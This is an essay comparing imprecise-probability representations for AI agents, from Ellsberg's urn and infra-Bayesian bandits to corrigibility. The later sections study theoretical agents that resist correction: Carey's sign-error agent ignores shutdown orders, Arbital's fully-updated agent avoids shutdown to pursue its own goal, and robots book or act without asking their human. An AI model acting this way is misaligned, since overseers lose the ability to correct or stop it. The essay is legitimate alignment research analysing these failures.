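Maximin fits a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution can justify both preferences by expected value, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A maximin agent whose probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 has both preferences, because it judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning, which is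 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments suggest that the pattern is rarer than people usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead explain the pattern as a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged it.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga argued in 2010 that no rule for acting on a credal set is acceptable. Suppose an agent cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and has a probability of rain that ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers it two bets in a row, and it knows in advance that both are coming.

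| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. For an agent with a precise probability, at least one bet always has a positive expected value, because A's is positive if rain is less than 60 per cent likely and B's is positive if rain is more than 40 per cent likely. For the agent with the range, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If it applies E-admissibility to each bet separately, it may refuse both and gain nothing. Levi accepted this consequence because he saw no obligation to judge two decisions by the same distribution.

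Elga considers several ways to prevent the double refusal. The agent could bet as if its probability were 0.45, the midpoint of its range. But then it must put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and anyone who thinks the evidence can't justify an exact probability should be equally suspicious of an exact price. Or refusing A could narrow the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it would want B. But refusing a bet is no evidence about the weather, so it shouldn't make the agent more confident of rain any more than putting on a rain poncho should.

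The agent could also keep its beliefs unchanged and plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga objects by considering Sally, who has refused A and is now deciding whether to accept B. Her beliefs about rain and the payoffs from B are the same as they would be if she had never been offered A. Since Sally cares only about money, Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B after refusing A, yet leave her free to refuse B if she was never offered A.

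Elga (2012) acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument does not work against maximin. A maximin agent that looks ahead knows that if it accepts A, it will also accept B, because adding B turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, which on its own could lose as much as $7.50. Its first decision is therefore between $5 and nothing, so it accepts A. A maximin agent that judged each bet in isolation would refuse both. However, a maximin agent that looks ahead must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

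E-admissibility also gives the right answer if the agent chooses between complete plans. The best plan has an expected value of at least $5 under every probability function in the set, so refusing every bet is never the best plan. But an agent that plans to refuse A and accept B must still accept B when it is offered, and Sally's case is meant to show that the agent has no reason to.

*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and defends rules that permit but don't require an agent to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion, and that credal sets could still describe belief well without a good decision rule. These are reasonable defenses of credal sets as a theory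 of belief, but they are less helpful to an agent's designer, who would presumably want it to collect the $5. The designer therefore has good reason to make the agent look ahead or keep to its plans.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

Even a wide credal set can leave out the truth, and so can an ordinary prior. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and starts with a uniform prior over the possible biases. The results actually come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After 127 tosses the agent has seen 85 heads, and its credence in heads is 0.67. The next 128 tosses are all tails, which lowers its credence in heads to 0.33, but the 256 tosses after that are all heads. More data never corrects the error, because conditioning only moves credence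 between the agent's hypotheses, all of which are false.

The standard guarantees for Bayesian learning require a *grain of truth*, meaning that the true hypothesis has a positive prior probability. Gelb argues that no agent acting in the real world can expect this. The world is more complex than any agent in it, and an agent can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. A grain of truth is even harder to expect when the world contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to it. If both players use strategies outside the class, each is wrong about the other.

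One of Gelb's readers objected that an agent can sometimes learn about processes it couldn't simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, or the size of the largest group with no links. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the agent can choose the network, it can find out which one the function returns by picking a network in which every point is linked to every other. The answer is then the total number of points in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are rare and contrived, and that no list of hypotheses an agent could learn from would include an exact description of the universe.

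*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) presents infra-Bayesianism as a solution to this problem. Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses to be incomplete. The AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of an agent that sees one bit, a 0 or a 1, each day. The agent can have a hypothesis about the even-numbered bits that leaves the odd-numbered ones open. In effect, this hypothesis is a credal set containing every distribution that fits what it specifies about the even bits. It can be true even if a very complicated process produces the odd ones.

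The agent can assign ordinary probabilities to several such hypotheses and learn which of them fit, while assuming the worst about whatever each one leaves open. The true distribution has to lie in at least one of the sets. A designer can ensure this by including the set of all distributions, but that hypothesis is useless for planning because it doesn't rule out any outcome.

Gelb illustrates the benefit with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 probability of yes. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one of them and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, considers his answer unrelated to the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega knows how Bob will answer each question and picks one he will get wrong if it can. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time,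 so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega's choice could depend on the answers. Every bet has a negative worst case, so she refuses. Bob could refuse too if he believed that whichever answer he gave would probably be wrong, but Gelb considers that an odd belief about cause and effect.

Refusing to bet doesn't require any learning. Kosoy and Pathak study learning with *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees what each choice brings. In their version, a hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis at the start, and in each round may use any distribution in the set for the chosen arm. They measure the learner's *regret*, its total shortfall, against the best average reward it could have guaranteed itself if it had known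 the true hypothesis:

$$V = \max_{\text{arms } x}\ \min_{P \text{ in the set for } x} \text{expected reward of } x \text{ under } P.$$

For a family of problems in which linear equations connect each arm to its possible average outcomes, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T. Regret grows only about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The learner may never discover the whole true hypothesis, but it doesn't need to learn about possibilities that the adversary never uses. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so those problems probably have no efficient algorithm.

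### Counting what can no longer happen

Maximin can lead an agent to break its own plans. Suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $1. Otherwise, the agent must bet on red or blue, and wins $1 if the bet is right. Before the draw, a plan to bet on blue wins if the marble is blue or yellow, so it is worth 67 cents under every member of the set. A plan to bet on red wins if the marble is red or yellow, so it might be worth only 33 cents. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue.

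The agent then learns that the marble isn't yellow. If it conditions every member of the set on this, its probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and its probability of blue from 0 to 2/3. Under maximin it now prefers red, so it drops the plan it had made for exactly this announcement.

The infra-Bayesian remedy is to store more than a distribution. An *affine measure* is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor of at least 0, and b is an offset, also at least 0. It gives a plan with payoffs f the value

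$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b,$$

where 𝔼 is the expected value under μ. The agent's belief is a set of affine measures, and the *lower expectation* of a plan is the lowest value that any of them gives it (or the limit, if they only approach a lowest value). The agent chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation. An ordinary credal set is the case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

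When the agent learns that some branches of the future are ruled out, it removes their probability from each measure but keeps their value by adding it to the offset. Let L be 1 on the branches that remain and 0 on the others, and let g be the payoffs the agent would have received on the others. The update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b) \;\longrightarrow\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr).$$

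In the urn example, a member of the set that assigned blue a probability of 1/3 also assigned yellow 1/3. After the news, it still assigns 1/3 to red and 1/3 to blue, and its offset rises by 1/3 of a dollar, which was its expected payoff from yellow.

| Original probability of blue | Left on red | Left on blue | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
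| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst case is again 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue, so the agent keeps to its plan. The same thing happens in general, because the update only regroups the terms of a sum. Before the news, the value of receiving f on the remaining branches and g on the others was

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Lf + (1-L)g] + b = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Lf] + \bigl(b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)g]\bigr),$$

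and the right-hand side is its value after the news. Since each measure gives the same value as before, so does the worst of them. The agent then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. This doesn't affect the ranking of plans, and in the urn it changes nothing. If the set has only one member, every option gets the same offset and the same scale, so the agent ranks its options just as it would after ordinary conditioning.

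This consistency makes the agent's choice between red and blue depend on a prize it can no longer win. If the prize for yellow had been nothing, all the offsets would be zero and the agent would bet on red. Elga's point about Sally applies here, since an agent that cares only about money faces the same remaining payoffs and has the same evidence in both cases. A defender can answer that the agent is carrying out the plan with the best guarantee, and that an agent which ignored the lost prize would predictably undo that plan. In this example, a maximin agent must either let the lost prize count or reverse its decision.

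### Tests on small problems

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof-of-concept agent that works this way. The agent handles repeated decisions with a few possible outcomes and stores only the affine measures that can affect a worst case. The designer can combine hypotheses with weights, as in an ordinary prior, or without weights, so that only the worst hypothesis counts. With a single affine measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four simple bandit problems.

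One experiment used a two-armed bandit in which each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 could change unpredictably at every step. The first arm's chance always lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. By design, it never switches to the first arm, however high that arm's chance of reward has been, because an adversary could be making the arm look good to lure the agent in. If the first arm's chance stayed at 0.7 and the second's at 0.4, the agent would forever average 0.3 less per pull than it could have. It would still have no regret by Kosoy and Pathak's measure, because it gets as much as it could have guaranteed.

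Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one corner of the range, so some of them pulled the first arm, which can lose up to 0.5 per pull. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pull the second arm too, so the experiment mainly shows that a Bayesian agent can do badly with a badly chosen prior.

They also tested *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with $10 only if it predicts that the agent will not take a second, transparent box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, and both boxes when it was below. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no range of probabilities to be cautious about. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, including their effect on the prediction.

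The *trap bandit* is a better test of caution. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must find out which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was which, but none to whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected value. Regret here is how far an agent's expected reward falls below that of the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

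| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent whose prior wrongly treated risk as rare, but no better than the one with the right prior. Thompson sampling, which chooses arms more randomly, hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. That agent still met a catastrophe in 64.5 per cent of runs.

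When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. The regrets in the table fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of a trapped arm had a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. On those figures, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 then means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. If one world in a hundred is risky, the Bayesian agent's rare disasters would add only about 10 to its average regret, even if it pulled the trapped arm 100 times in every risky world.

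### The set, the rule and the prior

The same figures determine how wrong a Bayesian's prior must be before it falls into the trap. The higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 per pull in a safe world and 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 in a risky one, while the other arm is worth 0.3 in both. An agent with credence α that its world is risky therefore values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 10α, which exceeds 0.3 only if α is below 0.04. A Bayesian that gave risky worlds a probability of 10 or 50 per cent would also avoid whichever arm seemed to give the higher reward. The experiment used a prior of 1 per cent when the truth was 99 per cent, an error of about 40 decibels.

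That Bayesian also learns about the danger very slowly. A hundred pulls without a catastrophe are only weak evidence of safety, but a single catastrophe proves that the world is risky, so the agent tends to change its mind only after a catastrophe. The infra-Bayesian agent, by contrast, avoids the only arm that could give it evidence about whether the world is safe.

Maximin, rather than the set itself, makes the agent cautious, so that it acts almost as if it were certain of the risk. With the same two possibilities, an agent using E-admissibility could pull either arm, because the safe hypothesis favours one and the risky hypothesis favours the other. Using a set means the designer doesn't have to say how probable risky worlds are, which is an advantage if nobody knows and a catastrophe would be much worse than years of lower rewards.

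The designer still has to choose which worlds to include, and with maximin that choice can matter more than any prior. Suppose the designer adds a third kind of world, in which only the lower-paying arm has the trap. Even if that world is far-fetched, it lowers the worst case for the lower-paying arm to 0.3 − 10 = −9.7, slightly below the other arm's −9.3. A maximin agent that had to choose one arm would switch to the better-paying one, and an agent that could randomize would pull each arm half the time. A Bayesian that gave the new world a probability of one in a million would hardly change its estimates.

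## Does the representation affect whether an agent accepts correction?

If a designer leaves an important possibility out of an agent's beliefs, the agent's operators may notice later and want to correct the agent or switch it off. *Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to let them. An agent that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if it is switched off. One proposed remedy is to make the agent unsure what its operators want, so that an order to stop gives it useful evidence about what they want. Whether this works may depend on how the agent represents its uncertainty.

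### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human, but only the human knows what that is. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is U, which may be negative. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead, for U, or switch it off, for 0.

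A rational human lets the robot go ahead only if U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth U if the plan is good and 0 if it is bad, so the robot's incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's gain from waiting is never negative, and that it is positive if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and is willing to wait only if the human is sure to choose rationally. The theorem also needs the human's choice to depend on U. If lightning tripped the switch at random, the robot would do better to decide for itself.

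*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the theorem with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob spreads its credence about the booking's value to her evenly from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. In a second case, Rob is more confident that Alice would approve, and spreads its credence evenly from −10 to 90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

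The gain from asking is the average loss that Alice's veto prevents. For an even spread from −a to b, with b at least as large as a, it is

$$\int_{-a}^{0} \frac{-u}{a+b}\,du = \frac{a^2}{2(a+b)},$$

which gives 8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

### How quickly the gain shrinks

Cromwell's rule would keep Rob from becoming certain that Alice wants the hotel, so the gain would never reach zero, but it would soon become very small.

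| Range of values | Credence that Alice doesn't want the hotel | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 0.4 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| −0.1 to 99.9 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

Each time Rob's doubt falls by a factor of 10, the gain from asking falls by a factor of 100, because bad outcomes become milder as well as rarer. The gain falls more slowly if the rare outcome stays terrible. A one in a million chance of losing a million units is an expected loss of 1 unit, so asking is still worthwhile if it uses up less than that.

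If asking takes time that Alice values at even 1 unit, Rob should book without asking in the second case, despite its 10 per cent doubt. The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but so annoying that nobody would use it, and a robot that cares about its owner's time will sometimes act without asking. A ban on extreme credences therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will defer.

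A designer could strengthen a robot's incentive to accept correction by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Can it be bad to listen?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. As Neth presents it, an agent will learn exactly one of several possible pieces of evidence E before choosing an action f. Then

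$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f].$$

The left side is the expected value of choosing after learning, and the right side is the value of choosing now. After learning, the agent can still take the action it would have taken anyway, and sometimes it will find a better one. The theorem assumes the information is free, that learning it doesn't change the agent's options or goals, and that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update by conditioning.

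An agent with a credal set may not satisfy these assumptions. In the earlier example of the coin and the boxing match, either report from the witness would widen the agent's probability for heads from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9. Before the report, a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails has an expected value of 5 cents. After either report, its worst expected value is −79 cents, so a maximin agent would refuse it. The agent would therefore pay up to 5 cents beforehand to avoid hearing the witness.

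The agent loses the 5 cents because, as with Ellsberg's urn, it would drop its earlier plan after conditioning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) shows that the plan with the best guarantee is sometimes to ignore the observation. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that free information never has negative value for a maximin agent that commits to a plan in advance, if it can plan to ignore the information. If the agent has to act on the information, the information can have negative value. In Iskandar's example, a safe action always yields 0, while a risky one yields 1 if a signal matches a hidden fact and −1 if it doesn't. As far as the agent knows, the signal could always match the fact or never match it. If the agent must take the risky action after one signal and the safe action after the other, its worst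 expected payoff is −1/2.

If Alice never makes a mistake, imprecise credences give Rob no reason to avoid asking her. Asking gives the same result as booking if she wants the hotel and avoids a loss if she doesn't, and it is at least as good as switching off in both situations. Asking therefore has at least as high an expected value as either alternative under every distribution in every credal set, so the form in which Rob stores its uncertainty makes no difference. Neth argues that agents with imprecise credences might not defer to us because they might not value learning about our preferences, but this comparison doesn't rely on the value of information. Even if Rob keeps the final decision, Alice's answer reveals whether the booking has a positive value, so the same action is best under every distribution in its credal set.

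Neth acknowledges in a footnote that it matters whether Alice's decision takes effect automatically. If it doesn't, an agent that doubts whether it will update correctly might refuse to listen even to a perfect adviser. An agent with a credal set has a reason to refuse only if the adviser might be wrong.

Alice also has to know everything relevant that Rob knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues give an example in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where an assistant has written code to delete some files. The code is written for one of two operating systems, an old one or a new one. Only the assistant knows which one the code is for, and only the user knows which one the computer has.

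| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. When the assistant always asks, even a perfectly rational user can't tell from the request which code it has written. Giving the user more information can make the best assistant ask less often.

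### When the human can be wrong

Neth next supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. She may misspeak, lie or deceive herself, or Rob may mishear her. Asking is then worth 18 − 26ε in the first case and 40.5 − 41ε in the second. The second value falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

| | Book at once | Ask, no errors | Ask, 1% errors | Ask, 5% errors |
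|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case (−40 to 60) | 10 | 18 | 17.74 | 16.7 |
| Second case (−10 to 90) | 40 | 40.5 | 40.09 | 38.45 |

For any even spread from −a to b, asking beats booking only if

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} > \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^2.$$

The left side is the odds that Alice answers correctly, and b/a is the odds that she wants the hotel. For Rob to ask her, her reliability in decibels must be more than twice his confidence. In the second case, his confidence is 9.5 decibels, so her reliability must exceed 19. If Rob were 99 per cent confident, or 20 decibels, Alice would need 40, which means fewer than one mistake in about 10,000 answers. However reliable Alice is, Rob would therefore stop asking her at some finite level of confidence.

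Suppose Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time and says no. Rob's credence that she wants the hotel drops from 0.9 to about 0.16. But a wanted booking gains 45 on average and an unwanted one loses 5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob is happy to hear Alice's answer, but will book whatever she says. Neth points out that deferring means giving up the choice, which is different from learning something before choosing.

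Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human whose log-odds of approving a plan are U/β, where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here π(U) is the human's probability of approving, π′ is how fast it rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human is sensitive to U. A confident robot should act without waiting if the human is often mistaken, and sometimes this is the right result. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

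How Rob represents its uncertainty about Alice's reliability now affects its choice. In the second case, if it assigns her a precise error rate of 1 per cent, it asks. If its credal set allows any rate from 0 to 5 per cent and it uses maximin, it books, because the lowest expected value is 38.45 for asking and 40 for booking. Under E-admissibility it may do either, since asking is best at 0 per cent and booking is best at 5. A maximin agent would still ask if the range stopped at 1 per cent. An agent with a range from 0 to 100 per cent would book in both cases, and belief inertia would prevent it from learning that Alice is reliable, however good her record.

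Imprecision about the hotel has the opposite effect. Suppose Rob also can't tell which of the two cases it is in, so its credal set contains both. The worst expected value is now 10 for booking and 16.7 for asking, so a maximin agent asks. An agent with a precise credence of 0.9 in the second case and an error rate of 5 per cent would book, because the expected value is 37 for booking and 36.3 for asking. Credal sets therefore don't make an agent generally more or less corrigible. With maximin, wide uncertainty about the plan favours asking, while wide uncertainty about the human favours acting alone.

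Suppose Rob is completely ignorant about the hotel, so its credal set contains every distribution over values from −10 to 90. Booking could lose 10, while asking an infallible Alice and switching off both guarantee at least 0, so under maximin Rob is indifferent between asking and switching off. If Alice might be wrong 5 per cent of the time, asking has a worst expected value of −0.5, so Rob switches itself off, which means it never resists correction but also never books a hotel.

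An agent can also mistake indecision for error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who compare pairs of answers to train language models. They usually have to pick one answer even if they find the two incomparable. Someone who finds them incomparable may pick at random, and so choose differently the next time. An agent that assumes she always has a preference will conclude that she makes mistakes. If she picked at random in a tenth of her choices, and the agent counted half of those picks as mistakes, it would estimate an error rate of 5 per cent, which is enough to stop it from asking in the second hotel case. A representation that allows for incomparable options would avoid this. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if a human is only boundedly rational, an agent will stay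 under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her preferences.

### What ranks would imply

The off-switch theorem compares expected values, which ranks don't provide, but we can use Pearl's method of grading outcomes in powers of a small number to infer how an agent with ranks might behave. Suppose "Alice doesn't want the hotel" has rank k, "Alice answers wrongly" has rank h, and a bad booking does about as much harm as a good one does good. The loss that asking might prevent is then k powers of that number below the full stakes, and the gain that a wrong answer might forfeit is h powers below. The agent should ask if h is larger than k and book if h is smaller. If they are equal, the method doesn't determine which is better.

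In the second hotel case, with an error rate of 1 per cent and steps of a factor of ten, k is 1 and h is 2. But a good booking gains about nine times what a bad one loses, which is roughly one more step, so the two sides tie and the agent can't distinguish 40.09 from 40.

With finite ranks, enough independent objections would make the agent believe that Alice doesn't want the hotel, although it might have booked by then. If the agent gives infinite rank to Alice not wanting the hotel and finite rank to her answer being wrong, it sees no benefit in asking her and treats every objection as a mistake. If only a wrong answer has infinite rank, it always accepts what she says. If both have infinite rank, the agent has ruled out any objection from her, so what it believes after she objects depends on the convention its designer has chosen for impossible evidence.

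### When the agent's model is wrong

In these examples, Rob's beliefs at least include the truth. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers an agent whose programmers may have made a sign error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A hidden fact about the human, θ, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky path is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, either 2 or −50. A safe path is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. In one case out of ten, the programmers have written 2 + 52θ by mistake, so the agent thinks the risky path is worth 2 or 54.

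The faulty agent takes the risky path whatever the human says, because both of these values are higher than the value of any alternative. In the 5 per cent of cases where θ is also 1, the human loses 50. These cases alone lower the average result by 2.5, and the human can gain at most 2 in any game, so the human should expect to lose overall. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

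This agent's mistake is to give no credence to the possibility that the sign is wrong. Its initial credence of 0.5 about θ is correct, and neither storing it as log-odds nor widening it to the full range from 0 to 1 would change the agent's choice. The agent believes that the human gives random instructions less than 1 per cent of the time, so an order to shut down would be strong evidence of a sign error if the agent considered one possible. On Carey's figures, an initial credence of little more than 1 per cent in the correct function would have been enough to make it obey. Cromwell's rule can therefore help only with errors that the designer has included as hypotheses.

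Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent can't lower the human's expected reward by departing from instructions if its beliefs about what the human wants are correct given the evidence. In case those beliefs are wrong, they proposed that the agent first follow instructions for a while, then test whether its model predicts them well, and obey permanently if it doesn't. Carey describes an agent that would pass this test and still act badly. Its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it predicts perfectly when the human keeps choosing the good one. Once it acts for itself, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was to shut down, it will ignore every later order to do so.

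Neth concludes more generally that if people sometimes give misleading answers, whether the agent defers depends on its prior over their preferences. That prior is presumably just as hard to get right as a reward function that captures what people want, and the off-switch game was attractive because designers find such a function very hard to write down.

### When the agent has finished learning

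Another objection applies even if the human never makes a mistake. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an agent that believes one of three goals is right and that its programmers' behaviour depends on which one. While pursuing the first goal, it sees them approach the off switch and concludes that the right goal must be the second or the third. Because it can't do well by both at once, it might let the programmers take over, but it would do better to avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to resist now.

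Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this limitation. Their theorem assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore counts the agent's access to information among the conditions for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

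Resistance would do little harm if the agent were sure to reach the right goal. According to Arbital, a prior that reliably led there would largely solve alignment, but probably no one knows how to write one. Permanent doubt doesn't help an agent that maximizes expected value, because if no observation can settle which goal is right, the agent averages over the remaining possibilities and pursues the average as if it were a fixed goal. A maximin agent doesn't average, so it could remain cautious, but it might also switch itself off like Rob.

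A milder version of the problem arises when the agent has many tasks ahead. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that, in a game of 100 rounds, an agent ordered to switch off in response to its first proposal would rather skip a turn and propose something else. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", can restore obedience, because the agent can then infer from an order to switch off that none of its other plans is worth trying either.

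### Deference as part of the goal

Designers can instead make deference part of what the agent wants. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate goals in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of its scores on these goals. It scores +1 on the first goal if it waits and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. If its task score lies between −B and B, the weight on waiting must satisfy

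$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,$$

where α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on truthfulness, reversibility and the task. Suppose B is 100 and these three weights are 202, 201 and 1. A weight of 403 on waiting is then enough. Waiting gains 806 on the first goal, while the other three could together favour acting by at most 805.

This condition doesn't depend on the agent's confidence in its plan. Nayebi proves that the agent waits regardless of what it and the human know, and even if the human makes mistakes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this design doesn't require uncertainty about preferences. The off-switch result applies only to agents that already try to maximize a human's utility, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) therefore aims to make an agent with any goal accept updates.

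An agent built to defer does worse when the human is wrong. In the second hotel case, with 5 per cent errors, an agent that always asks gets 38.45 instead of 40. The designer also has to define and measure each goal correctly, much as Carey's programmers had to get the sign right. If the agent learns its goals from data, Nayebi's limit on the probability of failure rises in proportion to the errors in what the agent has learned and in its planning. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether that agent will ever violate these rules, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

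Benavoli and colleagues would give an instruction to shut down infinite priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. How the agent represents very small probabilities would then matter a great deal. If it gives every possibility a positive credence, almost anything it does will slightly change the probability that a shutdown succeeds. Even a change of one in a billion would outweigh the whole value of the task, so the task would hardly ever influence what the agent does. With Nayebi's finite weights, such a change would count for less than a millionth of a unit if the weight on keeping the switch usable were 300. An agent that represents uncertainty with ranks would probably treat the probabilities before and after the change as equal, and choose based on the task.
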